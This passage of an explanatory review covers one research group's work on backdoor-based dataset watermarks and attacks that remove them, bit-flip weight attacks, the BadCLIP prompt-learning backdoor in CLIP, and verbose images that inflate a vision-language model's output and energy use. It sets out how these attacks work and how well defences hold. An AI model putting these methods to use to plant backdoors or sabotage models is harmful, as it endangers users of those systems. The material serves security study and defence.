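Here m is the number of pairs, W is the share of images on which the mark works, β is an upper limit on P₀, and t* is the value that t must exceed. With a single pair, the left side is zero, so the condition cannot hold. With β at 0.05 and τ at 0.2, ten pairs require the mark to work on about 56% of images, and 100 pairs require about 33%. An owner can therefore test more images to prove a case even after someone has damaged the mark.

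In experiments on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, the average difference for models trained on the marked data was between 0.72 and 0.99. It was close to zero for models trained on unmarked data and for marked models tested with the wrong trigger. Marking the data lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. The method also worked on text and on network data, such as records of who collaborates with whom. On images, the evidence was weaker when the suspect model gave only its final answer, without probabilities.

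Retraining part of a stolen model on clean images weakened the mark, but the mark still worked more than 60% of the time. Anti-backdoor learning was a bigger threat because it could find the marked images in both image datasets. A thief could probably use ASD in the same way, since both defences look for images that a network learns unusually fast. Better defences against backdoors therefore tend to make this kind of mark easier to remove.

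### Making the mark less dangerous

Such a mark is a working backdoor in the model of everyone who uses the dataset, including people who have permission. Anyone who discovers the trigger could make all of these models label any bird a robin. The 2020 proposal called such marks harmless, and the 2022 test paper used the word in the narrow sense that ordinary accuracy hardly falls.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, raised this objection to their own group's method and proposed that the owner give the marked images random labels instead of the same one. The trained model still misclassifies images that contain the trigger, but nobody can choose which wrong label it gives.

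To measure this, they scored how widely the model's answers scatter when the trigger is present, where zero means that images of the same class always get the same answer. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0 and the new mark scored 2.25. The ownership test still worked, though it now measures how far the trigger lowers the probability of the correct class. That probability fell by 0.76 on average in models trained on the marked data and hardly changed in the innocent models.

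A car that misreads a stop sign whenever someone puts a sticker on it is unsafe, even if that person cannot choose what the car reads instead. Li and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could misuse their method and that it resisted existing defences, but argued that it was less of a threat than a targeted backdoor.

In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) went further and argued that no mark based on a backdoor can be truly harmless, because it always works by making the model wrong. Their method instead teaches the model to recognise images in a strange visual style, generated to be hard for ordinary models. The owner makes faint changes to some of the training images, leaving the labels correct, so that a model trained on them learns the style. On CIFAR-10, such models recognised about 90% of images in this style, while an unmarked model recognised only 13%.

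For each of the three marks, the table gives the share of marked test images that the model misclassifies. The figure in brackets is the difference from an unmarked model on the same images, so a negative number means the mark reduced the model's errors.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 (+0.91) | 1.00 (+0.60) |
| Untargeted, random labels | 0.85 (+0.76) | 0.84 (+0.44) |
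| Domain watermark | 0.10 (−0.77) | 0.42 (−0.52) |

The 0.42 on Tiny-ImageNet is not harm caused by the mark, since an unmarked model gets about 94% of these images wrong. It does weaken the evidence, because the stolen model classifies only 58% of the images correctly. The test still identified stolen models on both datasets.

This approach seems to solve the problem of harm, but it may create a risk of false accusations. An innocent company could train on more varied pictures and get a model that handles the strange style on its own. The main tests by Guo and colleagues do not rule this out, because the innocent models in them had either trained on the unmarked dataset or learned a different style.

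### What the marks are worth as evidence

In their 2025 copyright-evasion paper, Gao and colleagues attacked marks in models that generate pictures from text. An artist might mark a collection of drawings so that any model trained on them produces a hidden logo in response to a secret word. The attack again relies on the model learning the marked examples faster than the rest, which makes them detectable.

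Gao and colleagues tested four marks on three image collections. Their attack reduced the marks' average success rate from 92–98% to 1–3% and hardly changed the quality of the images. An existing backdoor defence, not designed for this purpose, reduced the rate to 11–14%.

As a result, a negative test is now weak evidence that a company did not use the data, at least for text-to-image models. A positive test is still strong evidence that it did, because removing marks does not make them appear in models trained without the data. All of the experiments used one older model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, and marks that other researchers had designed. The attack may work less well on the group's own marks for image classifiers, especially the domain watermark, which contains no backdoor.

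An owner who gets a positive result must also show that they chose the trigger before releasing the data. Otherwise they could search for a pattern that happens to push the suspect model towards some class, as an attacker searches for an adversarial example, and present it as their mark. Depositing the trigger with a third party before release would make such a claim much harder to fake. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) examines whether people can counterfeit marks.

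### Li's later work on defence

Li has continued to work on defences with colleagues outside Xia's group. *REFINE* (2025) is for people who receive a model already trained by someone else. Like the defences in the first row of the survey's scheme, it alters each input before it reaches the model. In earlier methods of this kind, mild changes often left the trigger working, while strong ones made the model misclassify ordinary images.

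REFINE avoids much of this trade-off by also changing what the model's answers mean. For example, the defender might decide that "truck" stands for "cat" and train a separate network to alter pictures of cats until the model answers "truck". Alterations this strong tend to destroy a trigger along with the original picture. The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like or to change the model.

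## Research with Tencent and the move to large models

From 2020 on, much of the group's security research involved people at Tencent. During this collaboration, Jiawang Bai and Kuofeng Gao moved from studying ordinary image classifiers to studying vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### What each side contributed

Baoyuan Wu earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2014 and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Wu worked at Tencent AI Lab from November 2016 to August 2020, then moved to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is in the same city as Xia's campus. Wu is now a tenured associate professor there and assistant dean for research at its School of Artificial Intelligence.

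Zhifeng Li and Wei Liu have worked together for much longer. In 2006 they co-wrote a paper on recognising faces in video, and in 2020 both were at Tencent AI Lab. Their 2024 papers with Xia's group list them at Tencent Data Platform, although Gao, whose internship they supervised, describes their team as the Hunyuan group. It is unclear where either works now.

In September 2020, Tencent's AI Lab and Zhuque Lab published a report on security threats at each stage of an AI system's life. Wu, Zhifeng Li, Liu and Yiming Li were among the six contributors from AI Lab, so Yiming Li was probably working there as a doctoral student.

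For the three main studies below, the first authors came from Tsinghua, and Tencent provided internships and senior researchers. Xia was co-corresponding author with Wu on the first study and with Zhifeng Li and Liu on the other two. All three papers acknowledge Chinese public grants, and none lists funding from Tencent.

### Changing a few bits in a stored model

In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), Bai, Wu and colleagues studied attacks that alter a model's weights in a device's memory. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular unaltered image while still classifying other images correctly. Jiawang Bai did the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab.

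Changing a few bits can matter because some are worth far more than others. In a common 8-bit format, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a weight is the total of the bits set to 1, multiplied by a fixed step size. The bits 00000101 make 5, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight is 0.05. Changing the last bit makes it 0.04, but changing the first makes it −1.23.

The network's last layer scores each class by multiplying features of the image by weights and adding the results. Suppose a photo scores 9 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and the altered weight multiplies a feature with a value of 3 in the cat score. Lowering that weight by 1.28 reduces the cat score by 3 × 1.28 = 3.84, to 5.16, so the model now labels the photo "dog".

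Bai and colleagues wrote the search for the right bits as an optimisation problem:

min over b of L₁ + λL₂, with at most k bits changed

Here b is the stored bits of the last-layer weights for two classes, the correct one and the one the attacker wants. L₁ measures how far the chosen image is from getting the wrong label, L₂ measures the errors on a sample of other images, and λ sets how much those errors matter. The limit k keeps the number of changed bits small, because physically changing memory takes time and can cause suspicious activity.

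For a ResNet-18, b contains 8,192 bits, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose seven of them, too many to try them all. Wu and Bernard Ghanem, who supervised Wu's postdoctoral work, had already developed a method for such problems. With two bits, the four possible settings are the corners of a square, and a circle through those corners meets the square nowhere else. The method searches over continuous numbers but requires the answer to lie both in the square and on the circle, which forces it to a corner. The same idea works with thousands of bits.

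The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images for every model in the main experiments. On ImageNet, it had to change an average of 7.37 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, compared with 18.54 for the best competing method. Accuracy on other images fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%.

The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on other images fell from 92.16% to 88.20%. This is probably because the attack disturbs two classes, which make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of ImageNet.

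Bai and colleagues also tested two protections. One, *piece-wise clustering*, trains the network to avoid weights close to zero. The other doubles the network's width by adding channels to each layer.

| Protection | CIFAR-10: accuracy before the attack | CIFAR-10: bits needed | ImageNet: accuracy before the attack | ImageNet: bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.16% | 5.57 | 69.50% | 7.37 |
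| Piece-wise clustering | 91.01% | 18.93 | 63.62% | 51.11 |
| Double width | 94.29% | 8.79 | 71.35% | 8.48 |

The attack still succeeded every time. On ImageNet, clustering made the attack take about seven times as much effort but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost six points. Neither protection checks whether the memory has changed. A device that regularly compared its weights with a trusted copy might catch even a seven-bit change.

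The study also assumes a powerful attacker who knows the model and its location in memory and can change any bit precisely. Other researchers have changed stored bits with lasers and by exploiting weaknesses in memory chips, but the study's main experiments measured only the effect of such changes, not how hard they are to make on a real device.

In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), Bai, Wu and colleagues extended the method to backdoors by searching for the bits to flip and a trigger together. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor in a finished model without poisoning its training data, so checking the data would not reveal it.

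### A backdoor in a model's prompts

The group's next target was CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when the image and the text match. To classify a photo, it compares the photo with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The probability of "dog" is:

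p(dog) = exp(s_dog/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the photo's similarity to the description of class i, the sum covers all the classes, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 88%. If the similarity to "cat" rises to 0.30, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

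People often adapt CLIP to a new task by *prompt learning*, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers learned from a few example images. This is much cheaper than retraining the whole model. Bai, Gao and colleagues, in *BadCLIP*, presented in 2024, showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor at this step. (Another team independently gave the same name to a different attack, which poisons CLIP's training data.)

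For example, a garden centre might pay a contractor to adapt CLIP to identify flowers in customers' photos. The contractor leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a small network that produces a prompt for each photo. Because the prompt depends on the photo, a faint pattern across the photo (the trigger) can change the prompt too. The trigger therefore moves CLIP's representation of the photo closer to the attacker's chosen flower, and also moves that flower's description closer to the photo.

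Bai and colleagues assumed the contractor knows CLIP's weights and has 16 example images per class. They tested the attack on 11 image datasets, training on half the classes in each and keeping the other half for testing. CoCoOp is a non-malicious prompt-learning method with a design similar to the attack's.

| Average over 11 collections | CLIP with handwritten prompts | CoCoOp | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
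| Accuracy on training classes | 69.3% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on new classes | 74.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Attack success on training classes | Not applicable | Not applicable | 99.5% |
| Attack success on new classes | Not applicable | Not applicable | 99.0% |

A customer who tested the model only on its training classes would see a useful improvement over plain CLIP and have little reason for suspicion. Testing it on new classes could sometimes reveal the attack. On new breeds in a collection of pet photos, BadCLIP scored 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp.

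The attack needed changing prompts to work reliably on new classes. When Bai and colleagues used the same learned prompt for every image, the attack still worked 95.3% of the time on training classes but only 2.2% of the time on new ones. With changing prompts, a backdoor learned on ImageNet worked at least 99.7% of the time on the ten other collections, including satellite images and photos of food.

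There is less evidence that BadCLIP resists defences. Bai and colleagues tried two defences on one dataset. Neural Cleanse did not flag the model, which is unsurprising because it looks for small patches that push images towards one class, whereas BadCLIP's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The other defence, which prunes parts of the network that react strongly to changes in the input, removed the backdoor only with a large loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

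A suspicious customer could more simply discard the contractor's network and return to handwritten prompts. CLIP's weights are still clean, so this removes the planted part of the backdoor. The trigger might still sometimes make CLIP misclassify images, as an ordinary adversarial example would, and the customer would lose about ten percentage points of accuracy on the training classes.

### Images that make a model write too much

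Gao then studied attacks that waste a model's time and electricity. A vision-language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Yang Bai and colleagues (2024) found that energy use and response time grow roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

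Their *verbose images* contain faint changes that make the end token less likely. Cutting a model's chance of stopping after each token from 10% to 1% would lengthen its average answer from 10 tokens to about 100. The changes also make the model less certain about each next token and its internal representations of the tokens more varied, which both help to disrupt the usual short caption. On the model BLIP-2, reducing the chance of the end token alone produced an average of 119 tokens, and combining all three aims produced 227.

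Gao and colleagues tested four open models, with a limit of 512 tokens and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. The table gives averages for 1,000 everyday photos from the MS-COCO collection.

| Model | Tokens, original → verbose | Increase in length | Energy per answer, original → verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 31.8 times | 10 → 407 joules |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 25.7 times | 16 → 322 joules |
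| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 2.2 times | 152 → 316 joules |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 7.1 times | 330 → 2,113 joules |

In the paper's main result, verbose images made answers 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. Each figure is the combined average length for all four models divided by their combined original length, so it doesn't show the large differences between models. InstructBLIP's increase would be hard to distinguish from normal use, since ordinary images of the same size can differ about fourfold in energy use when one shows more objects.

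The multiples also depend heavily on the length limit. This is what happened when Gao and colleagues changed the limit for BLIP-2:

| Length limit | Tokens, original | Tokens, verbose | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 61.6 | 7.8 times |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109.1 | 13.3 times |
| 512 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 times |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 417.7 | 51.1 times |

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, makes the same point that when attacks run to the limit, their reported multiples mostly reflect how the operator configured the model. The survey also describes an attack on *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The attack made these models write only 6 to 7 times as much as usual, but their output averaged 18,759 tokens, so it caused much more computation than any result in Gao's study despite the smaller multiple.

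A strict length limit would reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues argue that it would not solve the problem because people sometimes want long answers. In their example, MiniGPT-4 produced 10 tokens when asked for one sentence about a photo and 223 when asked for details. Their objection is strongest against a single limit for everyone. An operator could set a low limit for one-sentence requests and a higher one for detailed requests, although an attacker could then ask for detail to get the higher limit.

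Making a verbose image also takes a lot of energy. One image for BLIP-2 took about 67,000 joules to make and added about 300 joules each time the model processed it. An attacker would have to use it about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the attacker's own. A service that recognised repeated images and reused its earlier answers could prevent much of the extra energy use.

The largest effects required full access to the target model. When Gao and colleagues made images using BLIP-2 and gave them to MiniGPT-4, the answers still averaged 297 tokens. On BLIP, the same kind of image increased the average only from 10 tokens to 15. *VLMInferSlow*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, including Gao, calls the assumption of full access unrealistic for commercial services, where customers can only send inputs and receive answers.

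The long answers were often wrong as well. For BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photo rose from 11% to 80%. A user would probably notice this, but it might go undetected in an automated system that captions millions of images.

*Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) extended the work to models that process video. Their energy use and latency also grow roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Gao's 2026 paper on Inflate3D reports increases of up to 6.45 times in output length and energy use. This maximum is not directly comparable with the averages for verbose images.

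### Using the same methods to protect videos

*Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) uses similar methods to protect people who publish videos. Companies can collect videos from the Internet, have a model describe them, and use the descriptions to train systems that generate video from text. The study's watermarks are small changes to a video that interfere with these descriptions.

One type of watermark, called Ramblings, makes the model describe something that is not in the video. The other, called Mutes, makes the end token more likely, so the model writes very little. Mutes are close to the reverse of verbose images. In the study, the watermarks also affected text-to-video models trained on the descriptions.

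This kind of protection could weaken over time. The owner has to choose the watermark before publishing the video, but a company that has collected the video can try a newer model years later. The watermark may not work on that model, even if it works on current ones.

### A wider survey of large-model safety

Several people from the group's network also contributed to *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of more than 200 pages on the safety of large models and *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Xingjun Ma is the first of its 48 authors, who also include Baoyuan Wu, Yang Bai and Yiming Li, but not Xia. Three other authors hosted researchers from the network: James Bailey hosted Yisen Wang; Masashi Sugiyama, Dongxian Wu; and Tianwei Zhang, Yiming Li.

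The survey covers adversarial examples, poisoned data, backdoors and attacks that waste energy. It also covers *jailbreaks*, which cause a model to ignore its safety rules, and *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material that a model processes. Other sections cover the theft of data and models, and threats specific to agents.

Ma and the other authors call for more comprehensive safety tests, defences that remain practical for very large models, and more sustainable ways of collecting and using data. They also call for international collaboration on these problems. The need for practical defences applies to BadCLIP and verbose images, since neither paper proposed a defence.
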